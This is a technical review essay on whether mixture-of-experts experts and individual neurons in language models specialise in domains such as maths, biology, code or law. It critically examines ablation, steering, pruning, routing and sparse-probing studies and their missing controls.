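Removing almost any part of a network does some harm. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes a method for finding the experts that a model needs to answer a factual question. Switching off random experts did noticeable damage, as did switching off experts selected for a different question, but switching off the experts selected for the question being tested did considerably more. A drop in biology scores after removing a "biology" expert is therefore weak evidence that the expert specializes in biology, unless removing a comparable expert from the same layer, with a similar load, lowers those scores less.

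The test also needs a task from another domain, since some experts help with all text. The researcher should choose the domain in advance, because checking 64 experts against ten domains means checking 640 pairs. If noise alone makes 2.3% of them look significant, about 15 will seem to show a domain expert.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and removed the expert with the highest weight in one layer. The probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is weak evidence that the expert handles medicine in general, because the researchers picked it for its weight on this prompt and the result covers one word in one sentence.

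*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) comes closest to meeting all three requirements. The researchers fixed their rules for Command A+, a Cohere model, before the test. For each domain or language, they removed the 16 experts with the strongest preference for it. The group passed only if the damage to that domain or language exceeded the average for random groups of 16 by two standard deviations, and the worst damage to any other was at most a third as large. According to the paper's title, the apparent modularity "mostly dissolves". The same procedure found separate groups in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the test can detect them. But the result depended on how the researchers measured damage, and some samples were tiny, including one of only 25 maths problems.

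### Tripling one expert's weight

*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) concludes that they do. The researchers strengthened experts instead of removing them.

They begin by looking for the tokens that matter most in a domain's questions. Each token enters the model as a vector *e*, and the gradient of the model's loss *L* shows how quickly the loss would change if each number in that vector changed. They multiply the two entry by entry and take the length of the result:

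$$r = \lVert e \odot \nabla_e L \rVert$$

If *e* is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.1, −0.3), the product is (0.2, −0.3) and the token scores 0.36. This is a cheap estimate of how much deleting the token would matter. The highest-scoring tokens, somewhere between 15% and 50% of the total, count as domain-specific, and the rest count as common. Each expert then gets a score:

$$\text{score}(E_i) = P(E_i \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid E_i) - P(\text{common} \mid E_i)\big]$$

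The first factor is the expert's routing rate for domain *D*. The bracketed term is the share of the expert's tokens that are domain-specific minus the share that are common.

This formula does not compare domains with one another, so an expert that handles the most informative words in every subject would score highly for maths, biology and law and count as a specialist in each.

The formula can also rank an expert that receives few domain-specific tokens above one that receives many. Suppose 20% of all tokens are domain-specific. An expert that receives 20% of all tokens, of which 40% are domain-specific, scores 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.04. Another that receives 1% of all tokens, of which only 10% are domain-specific, scores 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.008 and ranks higher. This doesn't matter if some experts have positive scores, but that requires more than half of their tokens to be domain-specific.

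In their main experiment, Do and colleagues tested ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters on a 10% sample of the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In each model, they multiplied the router's weight for the top-scoring expert by 3 and rescaled the weights. In the toy layer, this would raise expert 3's weight from 0.27 to about 0.52. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%.

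Ten improvements out of ten would be unlikely by chance, so tripling the weight probably has an effect, unless the settings were tuned on the same questions. The smaller gains are weak evidence on their own. Each model answered about 135 of MMLU-Pro's roughly 1,350 maths questions, so a gain of 3 percentage points is about four more correct answers.

The much bigger problem is that the paper reports no test in which a randomly chosen expert was strengthened. Without one, we can't tell whether strengthening another frequently used expert would have helped as much as strengthening the maths expert. The researchers also didn't give chemistry questions to a model with strengthened biology experts. Their "non-target domains" are other tests of the same subjects.

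They extended the method to three sciences in four models, this time strengthening several experts at once. The table shows MMLU-Pro accuracy before and after.

| Model | Maths | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 85.0 → 86.3 | 87.6 → 88.6 | 78.1 → 80.0 | 76.2 → 78.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 75.3 → 78.3 | 73.9 → 75.2 | 58.7 → 65.8 | 56.5 → 59.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.5 → 74.5 | 76.4 → 78.7 | 62.0 → 65.7 | 48.9 → 49.6 |
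| gpt-oss-120b | 74.0 → 87.5 | 72.8 → 88.1 | 82.4 → 82.6 | 50.2 → 79.2 |

Domain steering's largest gain, in chemistry for gpt-oss-120b, probably came from easing a general limitation in the model rather than one specific to chemistry. An earlier method called RICE, which strengthens experts linked to reasoning instead of a subject, raised the same score to 78.0. Across the four subjects, RICE gained 12.3 points in this model, compared with 14.5 for domain steering. But RICE helped much less in the two Qwen models and made gpt-oss-20b worse, so a general limitation can't explain all of domain steering's gains.

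On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, steering raised gpt-oss-20b's biology accuracy by 36.8 points. This was evidently a gain of seven correct answers out of 19, since every biology score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/19. Both Qwen models gained one correct biology answer each.

The strongest evidence against the paper's claim to have found biology experts comes from its own tests on gpt-oss-20b. Multiplying the weights of 20 supposed biology experts by 5 raised accuracy in biology from 76.4% to 78.7%. Multiplying them by 0.1, which nearly silences them, also raised accuracy, to 77.0%. If the model relied on these experts for biology, weakening them should have lowered accuracy. Strengthening only the top five or ten, which had the best claim to be specialists, lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

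The study does suggest that a few changes to the router can improve some models' answers. It doesn't establish that domain experts exist.

Further training is another way to strengthen named experts. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) labelled experts in models that process both images and text by finding the vocabulary tokens that best match each expert's row in the router. They then trained only the experts labelled as relevant. On maths, medical and satellite images, this matched or beat training the whole model, while updating 22% to 47% of the parameters. The labels explain this result only if training the same number of randomly chosen experts works less well.

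### Removing what only one domain uses

The best evidence for domain experts comes from work on reducing the memory that models need. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. They ranked the experts by total router weight on maths, science and programming problems, and removed every expert that was in the top 128 for one domain but not the other two. They tested the model on AIME (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

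| Experts removed | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Maths only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each removal hurt its own domain by 8 to 12 points and hardly affected the others. There is no random group here, but the three removals act as controls for one another. If removing any large group of experts damaged maths, removing the code group should have done so too. (The groups may differ in size, which weakens the comparison a little.)

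These experts are useful in their domain, but "critical", the word Dong and colleagues use, is too strong. The model still solved 67% of the AIME problems without any of the experts distinctive to maths.

The result also depends on how they rank the experts. When they repeated the test with a measure that accounts for each expert's output, removing the code group lowered the LiveCodeBench score by only 1 point, and removing the maths group lowered the AIME score by 4. Only removing the science group still caused a large drop, of almost 13 points. They suspect that the new rankings overlap more between domains, leaving fewer experts to remove. If so, many of the experts that contribute most to code also contribute a lot to maths and science.

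### Keeping half the experts

That second measure comes from EASY-EP, their method for shrinking a model to fit one domain. They take 25 sample problems with the model's own answers, and score each expert by

$$I(E_i) = \sum_t g_i(x_t)\,\lVert E_i(x_t)\rVert \cdot s_t$$

The first part is the router's weight times the length of the expert's output. Herbst and colleagues also used this product to rank passages. The factor *s*ₜ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the token's hidden states before and after the routed experts act, so tokens that the experts barely change count for little. The method keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer and deletes the rest.

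The table shows DeepSeek-R1's scores with half of its experts. USMLE is the US medical licensing exam.

| Half chosen for | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | USMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 experts kept | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 | 92.7 |
| Maths | 79.2 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| Science | 64.6 | 70.1 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| Code | 38.0 | 39.9 | 61.1 | 41.8 |
| Six domains together | 75.9 | 70.4 | 57.6 | 91.2 |
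| At random | 8.3 | 35.0 | 21.0 | 57.7 |

When the model keeps the half of its experts chosen for code, it loses only 2 points on code but half of its score in competition maths, so the two tasks don't need the same experts. On the medical exam, the halves chosen for maths and code did worse than the random half. If other random halves do as well as this one, choosing experts for maths must discard more of the experts that medicine needs than choosing at random would.

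But the half of the experts chosen for code still does far better at maths than a random half, scoring 38.0 against 8.3, so code and maths also overlap a good deal. A single half chosen for six domains nearly matches the specialised halves on three of these four tests. With DeepSeek-V3-0324, a related model that doesn't reason at length, one shared half averaged 54.9 across eight tests, compared with 54.1 for the full model. Most of the experts deleted from that model weren't needed for any of the six domains.

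The type of sample text used to choose experts matters as much as its subject. When Dong and colleagues used pretraining-style maths text, instead of problems with R1's own solutions, to choose which experts to keep, R1 scored only 29.3 on AIME. With general web text, it scored zero. So the "maths half" is partly specialised for writing out long solutions in R1's style.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, tried something similar on seven models. Their method, REAP, scores each expert by multiplying the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector, then averaging over only the tokens it processes, so a rarely used expert with a strong effect can be kept. They kept the highest-scoring half of the experts in each layer, using coding examples to compute the scores (plus tool-use examples for the two largest models). The table shows average scores on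 code-writing tests and on eight multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Experts per layer | Code, all → half | Multiple choice, all → half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 29.6 → 16.5 | 73.6 → 67.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 16 | 52.2 → 47.2 | 73.8 → 68.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 64 | 52.3 → 44.1 | 72.1 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 55.8 → 54.1 | 72.1 → 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 58.0 → 51.5 | 74.7 → 55.4 |
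| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 160 | 63.6 → 61.9 | 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 384 | 63.1 → 62.4 | 78.0 → 64.3 |

Removing experts barely lowers the code scores of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, but Mixtral loses nearly half of its score. This fits the earlier counts, in which Mixtral used its eight experts about equally for every subject.

Usage counts can be a poor guide to which experts to keep. When Lasby and colleagues kept only the most-used half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts, its code score fell to 1.0, compared with 61.9 when they used REAP to choose which experts to keep.

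A comparison within Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which only a quarter of the experts were removed, separates code from other abilities more sharply. An expert's "total output" is the sum of the lengths of its output vectors over all the tokens it processes.

| Experts removed | Code | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Lowest total output on code | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| Lowest total output on web text | 0.0 | 71.3 |
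| Lowest REAP score on web text | 50.8 | 70.2 |

Removing the quarter of experts that contributed least on web text left the model unable to write code but barely changed its multiple-choice scores. Removing the quarter that contributed least on code had the opposite effect. This difference may not be due to subject, because the coding tests require the model to write a whole answer, while the multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities of given options. Lasby and colleagues say that several models shrunk using web text could no longer write anything coherent, so the missing experts may have been needed for writing answers in general.

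REAP, in the last row, used the same web text but kept most of the coding ability, presumably because it spared experts that the router rarely picks on web pages but that contribute strongly when picked. This suggests that removing such experts caused the loss of coding ability.

Neither study trained its models to work in this way, unlike EMO, whose document pools encourage experts to form separable groups.

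### Dispensable for code, important for code

These results are not enough to show either that some experts are code experts or that the others are experts for something else.

An expert can be dispensable for code because another expert does the same job. Suppose experts 1 and 2 can both close brackets. If a researcher removes one, the router sends the brackets to the other and the programs still run, but if the researcher removes both, every program breaks. A researcher who removed only one expert at a time would find both dispensable, even though closing brackets is all they do. An expert may also be dispensable because it adds very little on any text. Finally, a method that keeps exactly half of the experts discards the rest even if every expert helps with code to some degree.

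Conversely, an expert that a model needs for code may also handle other things, such as indentation, numbers, or the English sentences in which the model explains its program. Lasy and colleagues argue that one expert can carry out several separate computations and apply whichever suits the input. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expert that Zhuo and colleagues labelled "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" would pass any removal test for code, but its role in text about Star Wars would show up only if researchers tested for that too.

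Removing individual neurons has a far larger effect than removing whole experts. Zhou and colleagues set to zero the 10% of neurons most important for code, whichever experts they were in. Scores on two standard programming tests fell to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing the top neurons for maths reduced GSM8K scores to about 1% or less. Removing the same number of the least important neurons lowered scores on these tests by at most 5 points.

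Removing neurons that matter little for any domain is a very easy comparison, since the model should work without them. A better comparison is to remove the code neurons and test the model on medicine, because some of the neurons that matter most for code may matter for all text. Still, the collapse fits the idea that code depends on many experts that also serve other domains.

### When the router picks the wrong experts

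All of this assumes that the router picks useful experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues tested that assumption in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), using maths solutions written by the models themselves and known to be correct. For each token in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they took the 32 highest-scoring experts and added random noise to their scores to draw 32 alternative sets of eight. They then measured the probability the model gave the actual next token with each set.

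| Average probability with the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's set was the best of 33 | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For most tokens, the choice of experts hardly matters. On the hardest tokens, the router's set was the best of the 33 sets less than 1% of the time, while a random pick would be best 3% of the time. The best set raised the probability of the right token by 20 points. Yoon and colleagues found gaps of 12 to 25 points on such tokens in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

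The gap overstates how badly the router does, because the best set was picked after seeing the answer. The best of 33 random draws is typically about two standard deviations above the average, so a 20-point gap could arise by chance if the sets had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The router is also much better than choosing experts at random from the whole layer, which made a similar model's predictions far worse in Chen and Yao's tests.

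The router can be expected to make some mistakes, though, because training measures the loss only for the experts that ran. It gets no direct signal that an expert it didn't select would have done better on that token. Load balancing spreads the work across experts but ignores how useful their outputs are. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, to select the better sets of experts. Two models then did slightly better on competition maths, so at least a few of the mistakes seem correctable without changing any expert.

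A high routing rate for biology therefore shows which experts the router has learned to use for biology, which may not be the ones that would help most. The gains that Do and colleagues found may also have another explanation. Tripling an expert's weight changes the mixture on every token that uses it, including hard tokens, where the router's own mixture is often poor. That could improve a maths score even if the expert has no special connection with maths.

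## Topic neurons and neuron groups in dense models

Researchers have to find neuron groups in a dense model before they can study them, because its layers aren't already divided into groups. A dense model also has no router whose choices could link certain units to a domain such as biology.

One way to find neuron groups is to cluster neurons without subject labels, by similar weights or a tendency to fire on the same tokens, and then look at what each group responds to. This can produce groups that nobody can name. Another way is to start with a subject and pick the neurons whose activity best separates text on that subject from other text, or that matter most for the model's answers. This always produces a list of neurons, even if the model doesn't process the subject as a unit.

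### Grouping neurons without labels

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) turned ordinary feed-forward layers into mixtures of experts with the same parameters. It tested two ways of splitting a layer. One clusters neurons by their input weights, which determine what makes each neuron fire. The other puts neurons that often fire together on sample text in the same group. A small router then predicts which groups each input needs.

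The converted models used only 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters on any input and kept over 95% of their original performance. This would probably not be possible if the neurons were grouped at random. Suppose a token needs 5% of a layer's neurons and each group contains 32. Only about 19% of random groups would contain none of the needed neurons (0.95 to the power of 32), so skipping more groups than that would leave out some needed neurons. That the models could skip 70% to 90% suggests that neurons needed at the same time fall into groups.

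But the groups need not correspond to subjects. Suppose a layer has neurons A and B that fire on "enzyme" and "protein", C and D that fire on "return" and "print", and E that fires on almost every token. Grouping by co-activation separates A and B from C and D, and the two groups look like biology and code. E must also be assigned to a group, and that group will then seem to matter for all text.

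Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied whether such groups specialise in semantic functions (the meaning of words), knowledge functions (facts) or task functions (jobs such as classifying a sentence). Neurons that specialised in the same function tended to cluster in the same groups, and disturbing the activations of those groups significantly affected that function. These categories do not separate subjects such as biology and law, since facts about both count as knowledge.

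This structure apparently forms early in pre-training. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) made use of it in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* by fine-tuning standard models as mixtures of experts, without adding parameters.

More recent methods also allow groups to span several layers. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats neuron outputs like signals from a brain scan and applies independent component analysis, which splits a mixture of signals into parts that are as statistically independent as possible. Some of the resulting networks stayed much the same across different inputs and were crucial to the model's performance. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts a whole model's neurons into modules and its inputs into topics at the same time. Because the method fits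 the modules and topics to each other, some match between them is guaranteed, so the better test is whether the match holds on new text.

All of these methods also leave the number of groups to the analyst, whereas the boundaries between experts are built into the model. Dividing the same neurons into ten clusters may produce something like "science", while dividing them into a thousand may produce "enzyme names".

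### Neurons selected for medicine and law

The simplest way to select neurons for a subject is to run text about it through the model and take the neurons with the highest average activation. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) did this for medicine. Zeroing the top 1% of neurons reduced medical performance by 20%, and zeroing the top 5% reduced it by 62.6%. Zeroing every neuron reduced it by 93%, so zeroing the top 5% caused about two thirds of the full drop.

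This is weak evidence for medical neurons, because a neuron that fires strongly on all text also fires strongly on medical text. The selection rule would pick such a neuron, and removing it would worsen the model's performance on other text as well as medical text.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, ran a better test, with random controls and other subjects for comparison. They used three sets of legal questions (Chinese, American and Swiss), school maths, medical questions, everyday physical reasoning and translation. Their seven models were mostly dense, with gpt-oss-20b as an exception. For each neuron, they calculated

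$$A = h \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *P* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The derivative shows how quickly *P* would change with the activation, so *A* estimates how much *P* would fall if the neuron were set to zero. They averaged *A* over training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, and tested the model on other questions. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B.

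| Test | Full model | Top neurons for this test removed | Same number of random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law (LexEval) | 68.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
| US law (LexGLUE) | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Swiss law (LEXam) | 24.0 | 4.6 | 31.6 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 79.4 | 0.5 | 76.9 |
| Physical reasoning (PIQA) | 87.5 | 0.8 | 84.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.4 | 0.2 | 84.7 |

Loss of knowledge can't explain scores this low. PIQA offers two options per question, so a model that knew nothing about the physical world would still get about 50% by guessing. A score of 0.8% means that the model has almost stopped giving usable answers. Scoring neurons by *P* naturally leads to this, because a neuron that helps the model write an answer in the expected form raises *P* on every question, regardless of subject.

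Other results support the same conclusion. Removing random neurons from Qwen3-8B raised its score on Swiss law from 14.2% to 43.6%, and removing the "PIQA neurons" from gpt-oss-20b raised its PIQA score from 11% to 23%. Removing neurons is unlikely to have added knowledge in either case, but it could easily have changed how often the model answered in a form that the test accepted.

In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b, removing one test's neurons tended to have little effect on the other test scores. In both Qwen3 models, doing so brought nearly every test score close to zero. Yet only 474 of Qwen3-14B's 8,396 top neurons, or 6%, were on the lists for all seven tests, compared with 14% in Gemma-3-12B. Removing a few hundred neurons can apparently be enough to break a model. In an experiment that removed neurons in order of their scores, accuracy also began to fall clearly between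 the first 100 and the first 1,000.

Onami and colleagues therefore took the shared neurons off the lists and repeated the removals. In every model, removing the neurons left on a test's list damaged only that test. This is much better evidence for specialised neurons than the collapse in the table. Five of the seven tests are multiple choice, so neurons that only help to write an answer letter could have stayed on the lists, since maths and translation don't need them and they would not count as shared by all seven. But if many had stayed, removing them should have damaged the other multiple-choice tests too.

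The legal tests also shared relatively many neurons, and removing one test's neurons tended to lower scores on the others. The questions are in Chinese, English and German, so shared vocabulary can't easily explain this. Some neurons seem to matter for law in general, but the near-zero scores make it hard to tell how much of a model's legal knowledge depends on them.

### Groups for kinds of reasoning

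Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with answer formats in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which is probably the best-designed of the recent studies. They tested six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These four areas depend on different networks in the human brain.

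Each task consists of pairs of problems that are almost identical but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, Han and colleagues estimated what would happen if its activation on one problem were replaced with its activation on the other:

$$\text{effect} \approx (h_{\text{alternative}} - h_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial h}$$

Here *D* is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the alternative, and *D* rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the swap would lower *D* by about 1. A neuron that fires equally on both problems scores zero, which removes neurons that respond only to the answer format or to the presence of numbers.

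They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The lists for two tasks in the same area overlapped by 12.9% on average, against 3.0% for tasks in different areas. If these are Jaccard similarities, as in the paper's diagram of the overlaps, two lists from the same area typically share a little under a quarter of their neurons. Two random lists would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks in different areas share far more neurons than chance would produce. But most of the important neurons for one task aren't on the list for another task in the same area.

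Next they replaced the top neurons' activations for one task and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Area the neurons came from | Average drop on other tasks in that area | Average drop in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Both the size and the kind of damage depended on which neurons were removed. Models without the language neurons made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason, while models without the physical reasoning neurons wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions.

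Some tasks within an area are near-duplicates, such as arithmetic in different formats, which raises the averages. But when Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by shared neurons, without using the area labels, the clusters mostly matched the four areas. The adjusted Rand index was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-2, a much older and weaker model that understands such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. This only partly answers the objection, because the scores for a model that can't do a task may be mostly noise. Their direct comparison is stronger evidence, because the overlaps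 still carried information about the area after they accounted for how similar the prompts were in meaning.

These groups don't match the usual list of subjects. Code and mathematics belong to the same area, and biology and law don't appear. Comparing paired problems would also miss a biology neuron if one existed. Both versions of a question about enzymes are about biology, so a neuron that fired on any biology text would have the same activation on both and score zero.

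### Testing a single neuron with a sparse probe

A more direct approach is to find how few neurons are enough to detect a subject. Suppose a probe has to predict from a model's activations whether a token is inside a LaTeX formula. If the probe can use thousands of neurons, we learn little about any one of them from a good score. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced *k*-sparse probing, which limits the probe to *k* neurons.

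As Herbst and colleagues describe the method, each neuron *j* gets a score

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

Each neuron's score is the difference between its average activation on tokens that have the concept (*y* = 1) and on tokens that don't (*y* = 0). The probe keeps the *k* neurons with the highest scores and learns a weight for each. Suppose three neurons have average activations of 2.0, 0.9 and 1.5 inside formulas and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 elsewhere. Their scores are 1.8, 0.1 and 1.0, so the probe uses the first neuron if *k* is 1, and the first and third if *k* is 2. If accuracy is nearly as high with *k* = 1 as with *k* = 64, a single neuron carries almost all the information the probe uses.

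A probe can detect a concept accurately from one neuron even if that neuron also responds to other concepts. For example, a neuron that fires on both LaTeX and cake recipes would separate LaTeX from ordinary text almost perfectly if the sample contained few recipes. High accuracy with one neuron therefore doesn't quite show that the neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept, although Herbst and colleagues take it as a sign of this.

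### Are neurons cleaner inside experts?

Herbst and colleagues used sparse probes to compare neurons in experts with neurons in dense models. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts in four categories: parts of speech, LaTeX, code and types of ordinary text. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them examples of the concept. They trained each probe on three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest. For each concept and each number of neurons *k* from 1 to 64, they probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result.

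With a single neuron, experts often had F1 scores close to the maximum, while dense models scored much lower. The gap narrowed as the number of neurons, *k*, increased. OLMoE beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. Among the mixture-of-experts models, those that ran a smaller fraction of their experts did better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Mixtral. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

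The comparison gives experts two advantages unrelated to their neurons. First, they get more attempts. A dense model with 36 layers gets 36 probes per concept, while Qwen3-30B-A3B gets 6,144. Second, each expert's probe has fewer test tokens, which makes its score noisier, and taking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. The table shows what the best score would be if every probe in every model had a true accuracy of exactly 80%. It assumes that the probes' errors are independent, that experts receive equal loads, and that the best probe is chosen on the same tokens used to score it.

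| Model | Probes per concept | Test tokens per probe | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 36 layers | 36 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Luck alone would therefore produce the order seen in the results, with experts ahead of dense models and the models with the sparsest routing ahead of Mixtral. Real probes aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller than in the table, and the experts' neurons may also be cleaner. But Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, with no third set for choosing the best probe.

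The number of attempts would matter even without noise. With *k* = 1, each probe tests one neuron, so the comparison includes only the best-looking neuron from each layer of a dense model, but 1,024 neurons from across OLMoE. A fairer comparison would split each dense layer into random expert-sized blocks and probe every block.

The second advantage comes from the router. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, because they wanted to measure how the expert represents a concept after routing. But if an expert receives mostly LaTeX, its tokens are no longer half positive and half negative. If 95% of them were LaTeX, a probe that always answered "LaTeX" would have an F1 of 0.97 without using the neuron at all. Rebalancing each expert's tokens would prevent this, but Herbst and colleagues don't describe doing so.

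The filter also leaves out tokens that the expert didn't process. If the router sends 30% of LaTeX tokens to an expert, no neuron in that expert can detect more than 30% of LaTeX tokens. Testing a probe on all tokens, with activations set to zero wherever the expert didn't run, would show this limit.

inneratom-ai tested the router's role in a different way. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with *k*-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models thus comes from sorting the tokens, whatever does the sorting. The result may not extend to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token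 is being processed.

### What the 2026 neuron studies measured

Several groups argued in 2026 that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts less than the field had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata made the broadest version of this argument in October.

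In preliminary audits, an estimated 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

The estimate depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines of the period. Cammarata counts these weaker responses as part of one function and attributes them to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw only the final neuron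 might well call it polysemantic.

In work that appeared in November, Shone and Dunlap measured both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also traced how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

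Tigges and colleagues, also in November, tested whether a written description of a neuron predicts its behaviour. They studied neurons inside the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since almost any description that mentions Colorado will distinguish a Colorado neuron's passages from random text. Their other tests were harder. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, and the researchers could use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

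They also found that the model depends mainly on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%. This left the shared expert untouched, and inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included. Dense models needed a larger share for the same loss, ranging from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 21.5% in the largest, which still needs about 286,000 neurons per token.

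Not everyone accepts that neurons are readable. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread and as a fundamental difficulty for explaining neurons one at a time. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Most neurons could still be readable if Hilton is right, because reading hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one doesn't explain how they work together.

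### One job is usually much smaller than a domain

Even if Cammarata's 90% figure is right, it implies very little about whether models have neurons for whole fields such as biology or law. A neuron that responds only to the *Titanic* is too narrow to be called a history neuron. Similarly, if a neuron fires only on mentions of mitochondria, and one biology token in 5,000 mentions them, then all of its activity is in biology, but it does not fire on 99.98% of biology tokens, and removing it would barely change a model's score on a biology exam.

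Neurons also seem to become more specialized as networks grow. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to specific cars. If language models behave the same way, broad topic neurons should be easier to find in smaller models, and a domain in a large model would correspond to many neurons.

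Other neurons have functions that apply across domains. The neuron that adds "John" contributes to answering a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. Cammarata looked into the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations and found that it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which can happen in a novel, a news report or a physics problem. A neuron that closes brackets has a single clear function that isn't tied to any subject.

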